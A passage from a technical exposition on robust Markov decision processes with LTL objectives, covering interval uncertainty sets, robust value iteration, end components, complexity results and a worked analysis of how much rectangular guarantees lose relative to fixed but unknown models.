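| Same cell | 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Side cell | 0.6 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Intended cell | 0.9 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.66, which leaves 0.34 to distribute. Of this, 0.24 goes to the stairs and the same cell, and the last 0.10 goes to the side cell. The expected value is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. No allowed row gives a lower expected value, because any change would have to move probability from a next state with a lower value to one with a higher value.

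Linear programming offers another route to the same number. In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) replace nature's minimum with its dual, a maximization problem that has the same optimal value. With ℓ and u for the lower and upper bounds, the dual is

$$\max_{\lambda,\ \alpha\ge0,\ \beta\ge0}\ \lambda+\sum_{s'}\big(\ell(s')\alpha(s')-u(s')\beta(s')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda+\alpha(s')-\beta(s')\le V(s').$$

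In the stairwell example, the best λ is 0.6, the value of the side cell, whose probability lies strictly between its bounds. The intended cell has α = 0.3, the current cell has β = 0.2, and the stairs have β = 0.6. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.65, as before. Sorting is simpler inside value iteration, but the dual can be included in a larger optimization problem because it consists of linear inequalities.

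Likelihood regions need a numerical search. After projection, nature minimizes Σ p(j)V(j) over the rows with D(f ‖ p) ≤ δ, where f contains the observed frequencies. If the data include every possible next state, setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives a worst row of the form

$$p(j)=\frac{c\,f(j)}{V(j)-\mu},$$

where μ is a number below the smallest value and c makes the row sum to 1. As μ rises towards the smallest value, probability shifts to the worst next states and the divergence grows. The solver therefore only has to find the μ that uses up the budget δ, which it can do by repeated halving.

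Suppose an action succeeded in 80% of the observed trials, success has value 1 and failure value 0, and δ is 0.05. With μ = −1, the success probability is 0.667 and the divergence is 0.044, which is below δ. With μ = −0.5, the success probability is 0.571 and the divergence is 0.117, which is above δ. The midpoint −0.75 gives a divergence of 0.067, also above δ, so the answer lies between −1 and −0.75. Each step halves the range, so a precision of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) steps. This search is why the robust computation takes longer than the ordinary one, by a factor of log(1/ε) according to Wolff and colleagues.

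Intervals add less computation. The order of the next states depends only on the current values, so all product states can be sorted once per sweep and the same order used for every row. The rest of the sweep takes time proportional to the number of transitions. The automaton can add more computation than the uncertainty sets because it multiplies the number of states. In the worst case, the size of a deterministic automaton for an LTL formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length, although many practical tasks need only a few automaton states.

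### From values to a controller

After the last sweep, the algorithm selects a maximizing action in each undecided product state. The controller that runs on the real system keeps the automaton state in memory. At each step it reads the label of the current system state, updates the automaton state and looks up the action for the resulting pair. When it enters an accepting end component, it rotates through the kept actions. In their 2011 technical report, Wolff and colleagues abstract a dynamical system to a finite MDP, then apply the computed policy to the original system.

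*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a rectangular set whose row sets are defined by linear inequalities, including intervals and L1 sets, both the policy and nature have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless on the product. More memory therefore can't improve the policy's guarantee, and nature's worst strategy assigns one fixed row to each action in each product state. For a simple task such as F depot, where nothing matters after the automaton changes state, this means that a static nature with independent rows does as much harm as a switching one. If the models on the list are fixed, the rectangular value for such a task can be too low only because the merged set breaks the links between rows.

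A policy that fixes one action per state can be more restrictive than the task requires. Huynh and colleagues compute a *permissive* controller, which allows several actions in a state and guarantees the required probability whichever one the system takes. In their example, a robot can move fast, reaching the goal directly with probability 0.78, or take two safer steps at medium speed. If every probability may be off by 0.1, the fast action still succeeds with probability at least 0.68. It therefore meets a requirement of 0.65, but the medium action does not. Both actions become acceptable if the requirement is lowered to 0.6 or the uncertainty to 0.05.

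Their method marks each action as allowed or forbidden with a binary variable and maximizes the number of allowed actions in a mixed-integer linear program. A direct formulation needs one constraint for each extreme point of each row set. An interval row with 20 next states, each with probability between 0.04 and 0.06, has 184,756 extreme points. The dual formulation grows only linearly with the number of next states, and Huynh and colleagues report solving robotic benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of states. As in value iteration, loops need care. A dead end that returns to itself gives the constraint x ≤ x, which holds for every x, so the program must set its value to 0 explicitly.

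### When nature can rule out a transition

Wolff and colleagues' procedure assumes that all rows for a state-action pair have the same support. Nature can then change how likely a transition is but not whether it is possible, so the product has the same graph whatever nature chooses, and steps 3 and 4 need to find the end components only once.

This fails when an interval runs from 0 to a positive number. Suppose a robot must satisfy G F depot. From the yard, its only action leads to the depot with a probability between 0 and 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in the yard. From the depot, it always returns to the yard. The two places form an accepting end component in the graph, so the procedure returns a success probability of 1. But nature can keep the robot in the yard forever by always choosing 0, so the true guarantee is 0. A solver that does not check supports can therefore certify a policy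 that nature can always defeat, which is a far more serious error than a pessimistic answer.

Some models allow nature to rule out transitions by design. In an *MDP with set-valued transitions*, the model used in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, an action leads to sets of states with known probabilities, and nature chooses a state within the set. In the paper's example, a robot on a hexagonal grid tries to move forward. With probability 0.8 it ends up in one of two cells, depending on its exact position in the current cell, and with probability 0.1 each it drifts into one of two others. Nature's inner problem is then very simple, because the worst choice in each set is the state with the lowest value:

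$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{\Theta}T(s,a,\Theta)\ \min_{s'\in\Theta}V(s').$$

Here T(s, a, Θ) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the set Θ. If the two forward cells have values 0.9 and 0.7 and the drift cells 0.5 and 0.2, moving forward has value 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.63.

Ordinary end components are no longer reliable because nature can always avoid one of the two forward cells. The paper replaces them with a *winning region*, the states from which the policy can visit accepting states infinitely often with probability 1 against every nature. To find it, the algorithm splits each accepting state into an arrival copy, where the run stops, and a departure copy, from which it continues. Robust value iteration then computes the probability of reaching an arrival copy. If this probability is below 1 from some departure copy, the run might never reach another accepting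 state, so the algorithm discards that accepting state and starts again with the rest. Testing for exactly 1 needs care in code, because value iteration stopped at 0.991 for a state whose true value is 1 in the unlimited version of the two-door task.

The same paper reduces the size of the product by using a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*. This automaton has two deterministic parts, and the policy decides when to jump from the first to the second and where to land. A run is accepting if it visits an accepting state in the second part infinitely often. For the task of visiting three goal regions infinitely often while avoiding obstacles, this automaton had four states and the Rabin automaton had eight. On a grid of 20 by 10 cells, the product with the limit-deterministic automaton had 3,200 states and synthesis took 289 seconds, compared with 6,400 states and 748 seconds for the Rabin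 automaton.

On a smaller grid, the computed guarantee was 0.85, and the robot succeeded in 868 of 1,000 simulations with randomly chosen natures. This result is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because random natures are usually less adverse than the worst one and a 2,000-step simulation cannot determine whether an infinite run would satisfy the task.

Letting the policy choose the automaton's jumps can also make the computed value too low when nature can react to them. Suppose nature decides at every step whether a vehicle is on grass or on a road, and the task is G F road ∨ F G grass. Every run satisfies this task, since a vehicle that is on the road only finitely often must eventually stay on grass. But if the policy has to jump to a part of the automaton that checks only one side of the "or", nature can make either choice fail. If the policy picks the road,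 nature can keep the vehicle on grass from then on, and if it picks grass, nature can return the vehicle to the road again and again. The product then has value 0 although the true value is 1. The paper states that the two values are always equal, but its proof chooses the jumps after fixing nature's strategy. The computed value is still a valid lower bound, and the surveillance task avoids the problem because the policy can jump at the start without lowering the value. For tasks of the form "eventually always", a fully deterministic automaton is safer.

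Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, remove the support assumption for all compact row sets when the question is whether the policy can succeed with probability 1. Instead of following the edges of a graph, their algorithm asks two questions about a state s and a set of states B:

- Does some action give B a positive probability under *every* allowed row?
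- Does every action give B a positive probability under *some* allowed row?

The first determines whether the policy can force a positive probability of entering B, and the second whether nature can. In the yard, the policy cannot do this for the depot, because the uncertainty set includes the row with probability 0.

To find the states from which the policy can almost surely reach a target, the algorithm uses the first question repeatedly to find the hopeless states, where the policy cannot force any chance of success. It then uses the second question to find all states from which nature can force a chance of entering a hopeless state, and removes them along with every action that might lead to them. Removing actions can make more states hopeless, so the algorithm repeats both steps until nothing changes.

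The paper illustrates this with a chain of states s₁ to s₄ and a target s₅. In s₁, s₂ and s₃, action a leads to either the next state in the chain or the target, and both always have positive probability. State s₄ only leads back to itself. The first round removes s₄ and also s₃, where a is the only action. Action a is then unacceptable in s₂, because it might lead to s₃, and the only other action stays in s₂ forever. The second round therefore removes s₂, and the third removes s₁ for the same reason.

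The number of questions is at most proportional to the cube of the number of states. In tests on grid worlds and standard verification benchmarks, the algorithm solved 426 of 432 instances within a minute each. An earlier method based on average rewards solved 81, but it could handle only two of the three types of row set in the tests. The paper also proves that limit-sure and almost-sure success are equivalent in a rectangular robust MDP: if policies can get arbitrarily close to probability 1, some policy attains it.

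### Exact values and their complexity

The problem of computing probabilities between 0 and 1 took longer to solve. The 2026 paper by Asadi and colleagues computes them exactly, without the support assumption, when the row sets are defined by linear inequalities. It uses a *parity* condition, which gives each product state a number called a colour and accepts a run if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. Every LTL formula can be translated into a deterministic parity automaton. For G F depot, the depot can have colour 2 and every other state colour 1.

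The algorithm is a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Once the policy is fixed, only nature has choices left, so the evaluation step first finds the end components in which nature can keep the run and make the highest recurring colour odd. It then uses a linear program over flows to compute the maximum probability with which nature can reach one of them.

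Suppose the policy in the two-door example tries door a twice, and one unit of probability flows into the state "two left". If nature makes the door bad, 0.1 flows to "done" and 0.9 to "one left". From there, 0.09 flows to "done" and 0.81 to "failed". The total flow into "done" is 0.19, the same value as before. In general, the program has a variable x(s) for the expected number of visits to state s and a variable f(s, s′) for the expected number of moves from s to s′. The flow into each state must equal the flow out, and the proportions f(s, s′)/x(s) must form an allowed row. Multiplying the inequalities that define the row set by x(s) makes this condition linear, so one program finds nature's best rows for all states at once.

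The improvement step first looks for an action whose worst-case expected value is higher than the current value of its state, but a policy can be suboptimal even when no such action exists. Suppose a robot with the task G F depot can either wait in the yard or drive to the depot, which it always reaches, and the current policy waits. Both places then have value 0, because the robot returns from the depot to the yard and waits there. Driving once therefore does not raise the value, but driving every time satisfies the task with probability 1. When no single action helps, the algorithm groups states with equal values and uses the 2025 method to check whether some policy can satisfy the parity condition with probability 1 within a group, or leave the group only in ways that increase the value.

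The number of iterations is at most |A|^|S|, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and product states. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the problem, even though the uncertainty set is rectangular. Deciding whether the value is at least a given number is in NP ∩ coNP. A policy that reaches that number proves a "yes", a fixed choice of rows for nature proves a "no", and a computer can check either proof in polynomial time. The problem is at least as hard as solving turn-based stochastic parity games, for which researchers have sought a polynomial-time algorithm for decades. For a single known MDP, by contrast, linear programming computes the best probability in time polynomial in the size of the product.

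Better complexity bounds are known for easier questions. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) model each extreme point of a row set as an opponent's move, so known results about games apply. Deciding whether a policy can reach or avoid given states with probability 1 takes linear time, and deciding whether it can visit a state infinitely often with probability 1 takes quadratic time. General LTL tasks, and all questions about probabilities below 1, are in NP ∩ coNP. These bounds count the extreme points as part of the input, and interval rows with many next states can have very many of them, so even a linear-time algorithm can be slow. The bound of Asadi and colleagues applies when the row sets are described by inequalities, which is a much shorter input.

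*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that robust policy iteration takes polynomial time for robust MDPs whose rewards are discounted by a fixed factor at each step, if the uncertainty sets are state-action rectangular and given by inequalities. This result does not carry over directly to LTL, because satisfaction probabilities are not discounted.

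In practice, the exact method needed far fewer iterations than its worst-case bound. Asadi and colleagues compared it with an alternative that lists all extreme points and solves the resulting game, with a limit of 120 seconds per run. On randomly generated MDPs and an inventory problem, where the number of next states grew with the size of the model, their method was 10 to 100 times faster at the largest sizes the alternative could solve, and it handled inventory models with about 1,200 states. On a grid world with at most three next states per action, the alternative was about 10 times faster and solved grids with more than 10,000 states. The two methods returned the same values on every benchmark that both could solve, so the choice between them is a matter of speed and depends mainly on how many next states each action has.

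## Measuring how much the rectangular answer gives away

The rectangular value can equal the fixed-model value or fall short of it by almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Merging a list of models into intervals gives nature three freedoms that it lacks when one listed model stays in force. Adding them one at a time shows what each costs:

| What nature may choose | Best guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
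| One listed model for the whole run | F (the fixed-model value) |
| One listed row per state-action pair, kept for the whole run | S |
| Any listed row at every visit | T |
| Any row within the intervals at every visit | R |

Each line of the table gives nature all the options from the line above and adds new ones, so F ≥ S ≥ T ≥ R. We call F − S the *mixing loss*, S − T the *switching loss* and T − R the *widening loss*. A solver that keeps the listed rows returns T as the rectangular value, and one that uses intervals returns R.

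### Widening rows to intervals

Suppose two models disagree about a single action with three possible next states:

| Next state | Value | Model 1 | Model 2 | Interval | Worst row in the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 |

The action is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60 in model 1 and 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 in model 2, so the worst case over the models is 0.55. The intervals also allow the row (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which combines model 2's lower chance of finishing with model 1's higher chance of getting stuck. With that row, the action is worth 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50.

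A loss of 0.05 builds up over a run. If "undecided" now means that the system tries the same action again, the probability of finishing is the chance of "finished" divided by the combined chance of "finished" and "stuck". This is 0.625 in model 1, 0.6 in model 2 and 0.5 for the worst row in the intervals. For a task with three such stages in a row, the probability is 0.6³ = 0.216 in model 2 and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the intervals.

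Of the three losses, this one is the easiest to avoid. When the uncertainty is a list of k models, the solver can keep the listed rows, compute k weighted sums at each update and take the smallest. The loss is zero when there are only two possible next states.

### Mixing rows from different models

In the two-door example, trying a and then b succeeds with probability 0.91 in both models. No policy can guarantee more, so the fixed-model value is exactly 0.91. Using the same door twice succeeds with probability 0.99 in one model and 0.19 in the other, an average of 0.59, while using both doors averages 0.91. Every randomized policy is a mixture of these, so its average is at most 0.91, and its worst case cannot exceed its average.

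The rectangular value is only 0.19, because nature combines the bad row for a from model 2 with the bad row for b from model 1. Changing these rows between attempts would not lower the value further, so S and T are both 0.19. Widening also adds no loss, because each attempt has only two possible outcomes, so the whole loss of 0.72 comes from mixing.

How the loss divides between switching and mixing depends on which one nature is allowed first. Suppose nature may change models between attempts but must pick a complete listed model before it sees which door the policy tries. A policy that picks a door at random then succeeds with probability 0.5 at each attempt, or 0.75 over two. With switching allowed first, it lowers the success probability by 0.16, and mixing lowers it by a further 0.56.

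Mixing can lower the guarantee even when the policy has no choices and the run never revisits a state. Iyengar shows how with a version of the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green. Someone draws a ball, learns first whether it is green, and learns its exact colour one step later. Let the task be that the ball is red, and suppose that between 10 and 50 of the balls are blue. The probability of red is 30/90 = 1/3 whatever the number of blue balls. An MDP of the experiment, however, divides this probability between two uncertain rows:

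| Event | With 10 blue balls | With 50 blue balls |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is not green | 40/90 | 80/90 |
| A ball that is not green is red | 30/40 | 30/80 |

The product is 1/3 in each column. A rectangular set allows 10 blue balls for the draw and 50 for the announcement, which lowers the product to 40/90 × 30/80 = 1/6. A state-rectangular set lowers it just as much, because the two linked rows belong to different states.

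The loss is greatest when the models differ in which transitions are possible. Suppose the good door always opens, the bad door never does, and the task is F inside, with no limit on attempts. Trying one door and then the other succeeds in both models, so the fixed-model value is 1. The rectangular set also contains a model in which neither door ever opens, so the rectangular value is 0.

Giving the bad door even a small probability of opening, such as 0.01, would restore this guarantee if attempts were unlimited, because one would eventually succeed. It hardly helps when only two attempts are allowed. If the good door opens with probability 0.99 and the bad one with probability 0.01, trying each once succeeds with probability 0.9901, but the rectangular value is 0.0199. The loss can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1 even when all rows share the same support.

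Grand-Clément analyses a similar problem with rewards. Every second step, the decision-maker returns to a fork where one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. Which action is rewarded depends on which of two models applies. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing correctly would be worth 4.74. If the model is fixed, the decision-maker can guess once, see the result and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 4.29. If nature may change the model before each choice, the guarantee falls to 2.37. If nature can choose the model after seeing the action, as with a state-action rectangular set, the guarantee is 0.

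### Changing a row between visits

A machine with one uncertain state-action pair isolates the switching loss. In the state "ready" it tosses a coin, shows heads or tails for one step and returns to "ready". The coin lands heads with an unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6. As in the earlier coin example, the task is to get heads on the first toss and tails on the second, written in LTL as X heads ∧ XXX tails.

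A fixed coin succeeds with probability at least 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If p can change between tosses, the worst case is p = 0.4 for the first and p = 0.6 for the second, which lowers the probability to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The whole difference of 0.08 comes from switching, because a single uncertain state-action pair leaves no rows to mix across pairs, and two outcomes leave no room to widen the uncertainty set.

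This result seems to contradict a well-known theorem. Iyengar proved that, for a state-action rectangular set and a policy that depends only on the current state, a static nature and a switching nature lead to the same discounted reward. Let r(s, s′) be the reward for moving from s to s′, let λ < 1 be the discount factor, and let V(s) be the policy's guaranteed reward from state s against a switching nature. For a deterministic policy π, V satisfies

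$$V(s)=\min_{p\in U(s,\pi(s))}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,s')+\lambda V(s')\big).$$

Now take a row that attains this minimum in each state and keep it for the whole run. These rows form one fixed model. The policy's reward in that model satisfies the same equation with the chosen row in place of the minimum. Because λ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, and V is a solution. A static nature can therefore hold the policy down to V as well. It cannot do more harm than a switching nature, so the two values are equal. (If no row attains the minimum, Iyengar uses rows that come within any chosen distance of it.)

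This covers policies that ignore the past. Grand-Clément shows that, for compact state-action rectangular sets, such policies are also optimal against a static adversary. Iyengar remarked that policies without memory are not optimal against a static adversary and pointed to "universal" policies, which adapt to what they observe. Grand-Clément's proof shows that adapting cannot improve the worst case, so its benefit must lie in other models. For these sets, the switching loss is therefore always zero under discounted rewards. Suilen and colleagues mention a similar equivalence for the probability of reaching a target in interval Markov chains.

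The proof depends on V being a function of the system state alone. Whenever the run returns to s, the possible next states have the same values as before, so a row that was worst on one visit is worst on every visit. An LTL task breaks this pattern, because what counts as a good next state depends on how much of the task is already done. In the coin example, the pair (ready, toss) occurs with two different automaton states:

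| Automaton state | Value of heads | Value of tails | Nature's worst probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads needed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Heads seen, tails needed | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The equivalence still holds on the product, because the two tosses are different state-action pairs there and nature can keep one row for each throughout the run. But the two rows may assign different probabilities to the same physical coin, so the equivalence does not apply to a static nature on the real system.

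The rectangular guarantee can be 0 even when the guarantee for fixed but unknown dynamics is 1. Suppose a coin's probability of heads may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the task is for two successive tosses to agree at some point. If the probability is fixed, this happens with probability 1. If nature can change the probability before each toss, it can alternate between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example of the left and right positions, so that successive tosses never agree.

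Whether a task can have this loss depends on its automaton. Switching can matter only if the run can reach the same uncertain pair in different automaton states before the outcome is decided. For F depot and G ¬stairs, only one automaton state is undecided. For G F depot, the automaton state depends only on the latest label, so the system state determines it. Therefore, none of these three tasks has a switching loss.

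For the task F depot ∧ F charger, the rectangular answer can be more pessimistic than the answer for fixed but unknown dynamics. Suppose the depot and the charger lie at opposite ends of a corridor, and a steady wind of unknown direction blows along it. A fixed wind that hinders the robot on its way to the depot helps it on its way to the charger. With rectangular uncertainty in the product, the wind can blow against the robot on both trips, because its direction can depend on the automaton state, which shows which destination the robot has yet to visit.

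Repeated automaton states alone are not enough to cause a loss. In the two-door example, the doors appear in the states "two left" and "one left", but the bad row is worst in both. Suilen and colleagues report a related failure for robust partially observable MDPs, where static and switching natures can give different values even with state-action rectangular sets. There too, the same state and action can occur with different memories, and so with different plans.

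Allowing the dynamics to switch makes the guarantee needlessly low only if they really stay fixed. Iyengar contrasts road networks, where delays may have changed by the time a vehicle returns to a junction, with data networks, where packets may return before the delays change. If someone replaces the coin between tosses, 0.16 is the correct guarantee and 0.24 is too optimistic.

### When the rectangular answer loses nothing

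The rectangular answer loses nothing if a single model has the worst row everywhere. For example, if the coin machine's task is to show heads at least once in two tosses, a low probability of heads is bad at both tosses. A switching nature therefore uses p = 0.4 each time, and the guarantee is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, the same as with a fixed coin.

Models often have this property when they differ in one quantity and increasing it always makes the task harder. If a heavier parcel makes every manoeuvre of a drone less likely to succeed, and success always leads to a better state than failure, then every worst row comes from the heaviest parcel. The property depends on the task as well as the models, because a task that rewards slow, stable flight in one place and quick climbing in another may have a different worst weight in each.

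Questions about success with probability 1 also lose nothing when all the models share the same supports. In an ordinary MDP, as Raskin and Sankur point out, the set of states from which a policy can satisfy such a task with probability 1 depends only on the supports. The argument extends to a switching nature in three steps:

1. Suppose some policy succeeds with probability 1 in one of the models. Then there is also a memoryless policy on the product that does so, and from every state it can reach, some path leads to an accepting end component.
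2. All rows have the same support, so these paths exist whatever nature chooses. If the product has n states and δ is the smallest positive probability in any allowed row, a deterministic policy follows such a path within n steps with probability at least δⁿ. The chance of avoiding the accepting end components for m blocks of n steps is then at most (1 − δⁿ)ᵐ, which tends to 0.
3. Once inside an accepting end component, the policy rotates through the kept actions. The same bound shows that it visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1.

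The rectangular value is therefore 1 as well. Intervals built from the minimum and maximum over a finite list satisfy the condition, because the smallest of several positive numbers is positive. So if the rectangular value is below 1, no policy succeeds with probability 1 in any of the models, even one chosen with knowledge of which model is in force.

A rectangular set can give the exact probability of satisfying a formula and still greatly overestimate the time needed. If one door opens with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and attempts are unlimited, the rectangular value of F inside is 1. But the rectangular set also allows both doors to be bad, in which case the expected number of attempts is 10. A policy that alternates between the doors needs at most 1.9/0.91, or about 2.1, attempts on average in either of the original models.

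### A test with four numbers

Computing the fixed-model value exactly is hard in general, but a user can enclose it between numbers that are much easier to compute. Let R* be the rectangular value the solver returns, whichever row sets it used, and let π* be the policy it returns. Write the chain as

$$R^*\ \le\ \min_i\Pr(M_i,\pi^*,\varphi)\ \le\ \sup_\pi\min_i\Pr(M_i,\pi,\varphi)\ \le\ \min_i\max_\pi\Pr(M_i,\pi,\varphi).$$

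In words, the rectangular value is at most the worst result of the computed policy over the actual models. That result is at most the fixed-model value, and the fixed-model value is at most the smallest single-model optimum. Each inequality has a short proof:

- **Rectangular value ≤ worst result of the computed policy.** This is the inequality that makes merging safe, applied to π*: each Mᵢ corresponds to one of the switching natures.
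- **Worst result of the computed policy ≤ fixed-model value.** The fixed-model value is the best worst-case result over all policies, and π* is one of those policies.
- **Fixed-model value ≤ smallest single-model optimum.** Choose any model Mⱼ. For every policy π, the worst result over the list is at most Pr(Mⱼ, π, φ), which is at most the optimum for Mⱼ. The best worst-case result therefore cannot exceed the optimum of any model, including the one with the smallest optimum.

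For k models, the test takes one robust computation, k evaluations of the fixed policy π* and k ordinary MDP optimizations. Each evaluation applies π* to the product with the transition probabilities of Mᵢ, which gives a Markov chain. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the probability of reaching the accepting part.

Applied to the examples above, with an arbitrary choice among equally good actions, the test gives:

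| Example | Rectangular value | Computed policy, worst model | Fixed-model value | Smallest single-model optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, widened to intervals | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Two doors, policy tries a twice | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Two doors, policy tries a, then b | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Urn, red ball | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Coin, heads then tails | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
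| Coin, heads at least once | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Sure and impossible doors, policy always tries a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the model is fixed and on the list, the second column gives a better guarantee for π* than the first at no further risk, and reporting only the rectangular value understates what the policy achieves. No other policy can improve on π* by more than the difference between the second column and the last. If that difference is 0.01, searching for a better policy is hardly worth the effort.

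The second column matters in the door example because robust value iteration gives both doors the same value at every attempt, so the solver may return either policy. One guarantees 0.19 in the actual models and the other 0.91. When several actions tie, evaluating more than one of the tied policies is worthwhile. The middle inequality holds for any policy, so the highest result is a valid lower bound on the fixed-model value.

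The test also detects mistakes. If the computed policy's value in some model is below the rectangular value, either the row sets omit one of that model's rows or the solver has made an error, such as treating an end component as accepting when nature can rule out the transition that makes it accepting.

Ordinary value iteration that starts from 0 approaches a model's optimum from below, so stopping early can produce an "upper bound" that is below the optimum. Linear programming avoids this problem. So does interval iteration, which bounds the optimum from both sides and is one of the more accurate variants that Suilen and colleagues list.

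If the original set contains infinitely many fixed models, a finite sample still gives a valid upper bound, because the third proof applies to any single model. But the worst result over the sample is no longer a guarantee, since a model outside the sample may be worse. The rectangular value remains the safe lower bound unless the analyst can show where the worst model lies, as with the coin, where p(1 − p) is smallest at the ends of the range.

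### Certifying an exact answer

If the rectangular value equals the smallest single-model optimum, all four numbers are equal and the rectangular answer is exact. This happens whenever nature's optimal rows all come from one model. Let V be the solution of the robust value equations on the product, after merging the non-accepting end components, and assume that all rows for a pair have the same support. Suppose model Mⱼ attains nature's minimum for every action in every undecided product state. Then

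$$V(s,q)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s',q')=\max_a\ \sum_{s'}P_j(s,a,s')V(s',q').$$

The right side is that of the ordinary value equation for Mⱼ, which has only one solution, so V is the optimum for Mⱼ. The smallest single-model optimum is therefore at most the rectangular value. The chain already gives the reverse inequality, so the two are equal.

The condition covers every action, including those the policy never uses. When the policy tries door a twice, every row it encounters under nature's worst choice comes from model 2, so its worst-case result equals the rectangular value of 0.19. This does not make 0.19 the best guarantee, because nature's row for door b comes from model 1. Checking only the rows along the computed policy would miss the better policy that uses both doors.

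The rectangular answer can also be exact when the condition fails. If we add a third door that opens with probability 0.5 in both models and allow only one attempt, the rectangular value is 0.5, from the new door. The fixed-model value is also 0.5, because every door's probability of opening averages 0.5 over the two models. The smallest single-model optimum is 0.9, so the test leaves a gap even though the rectangular answer loses nothing. A wide gap below the single-model optimum may only reflect the value of knowing the model in advance.

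The transition rows that nature chooses in its worst response to the computed policy also help explain a loss. If nature uses the same row for a state-action pair in every automaton state, a static nature with independent rows could produce the same worst case, so switching does not lower this policy's guarantee. If the rows differ between automaton states, as in the coin example, switching may be responsible for the loss.

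### Published measurements

Few published experiments separate these losses. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker come close in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, because they build several rectangular sets from the same data. In their models, a few unknown parameters determine many transition probabilities. For example, a Mars rover sends messages over two channels of unknown reliability. The probability that a message gets through is a weighted sum of the two reliabilities, with known weights that depend on the rover's position.

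They simulate 100,000 runs, estimate a confidence interval for each distinct formula and keep the parameter values consistent with all the intervals. From these values they construct tighter intervals for the individual transitions, and also the exact set of rows possible for each state-action pair. In an aircraft benchmark, where the task is to avoid a crash until reaching a goal, the three sets guarantee the following probabilities for one fixed policy, the one that is optimal in the true model:

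| Number of states | Intervals estimated separately | Intervals from shared parameters | Exact row sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,463 | 0.670 | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| 39,028 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| 294,458 | 0.628 | 0.754 | 0.769 |

The widening loss, isolated in the last two columns, is between 0.006 and 0.015. Avoiding this loss made the solver take five to nine times as long, because it had to solve a linear program for each row instead of sorting the next states. Estimating the intervals separately lowered the guarantee by a further 0.049 to 0.126.

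On the rover benchmark with about 192,000 states, separate intervals gave a guarantee of 0, compared with 0.488 for intervals from shared parameters. This is probably because the method assigns the interval from 0 to 1 to any transition it has no data on, so in the worst case that step is certain to fail. With shared parameters, data collected elsewhere also provides information about these transitions. Computation with the exact row sets exceeded the two-hour time limit.

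Schnitzer and colleagues do not compute the worst case over the linked, non-rectangular set, which is NP-hard in general, so they do not measure how much mixing and switching lower the guarantee. However, the best-case values they report for each policy bound this loss, because the worst case over the linked set cannot exceed the best case over the larger rectangular set. For the exact row sets in the aircraft benchmark, the best-case values are 0.761, 0.858 and 0.838, so mixing and switching together lower this policy's guarantee by at most 0.036, 0.044 and 0.069.

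These losses are small because plentiful data left little uncertainty about the parameters. They are weak evidence of the loss to expect with a short list of rival models that differ as sharply as the two doors do. They were also measured for one fixed policy, and a different policy might gain more from the links between rows.

An earlier experiment by Iyengar measured how much performance the policy loses, rather than how loose the guarantee is. In simulated stopping problems, he compared a rectangular robust policy with the optimal policy for the estimated model. With sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15% less if the estimate was correct, and more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. He called the experiments preliminary. Both worst cases assume independent rows, so the worst-case comparison would probably be different for models that stay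 fixed.

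## Computing a policy for a fixed but unknown model

Keeping each listed model whole during the computation, as a MEMDP does, avoids the mixing and switching losses. All models share their labels, so one automaton works for all of them. Its product with the MEMDP is another MEMDP with the same number of models and a parity or Rabin condition in place of the LTL formula.

In this product, model i uses the same row Pᵢ(s, a) in every automaton state, so the guarantee for the coin that must show heads and then tails is 0.24, not 0.16.

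When the model is fixed, each transition is also evidence about every later one, so the automaton state no longer gives a policy all the memory it needs.

### Transitions that rule out models

A transition is *revealing* if it is possible in some of the remaining models and impossible in others. When one occurs, the policy can discard the models that do not allow it. Later observations cannot restore a discarded model, so the set of remaining models never grows during a run.

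*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives an example with three models. The policy can ask two questions, each answered "switch" or "stay", and must then guess the model. The first reply distinguishes model 1 from models 2 and 3, and the second distinguishes model 2 from model 3. The policy can therefore always guess correctly, although neither question alone is enough to identify the model.

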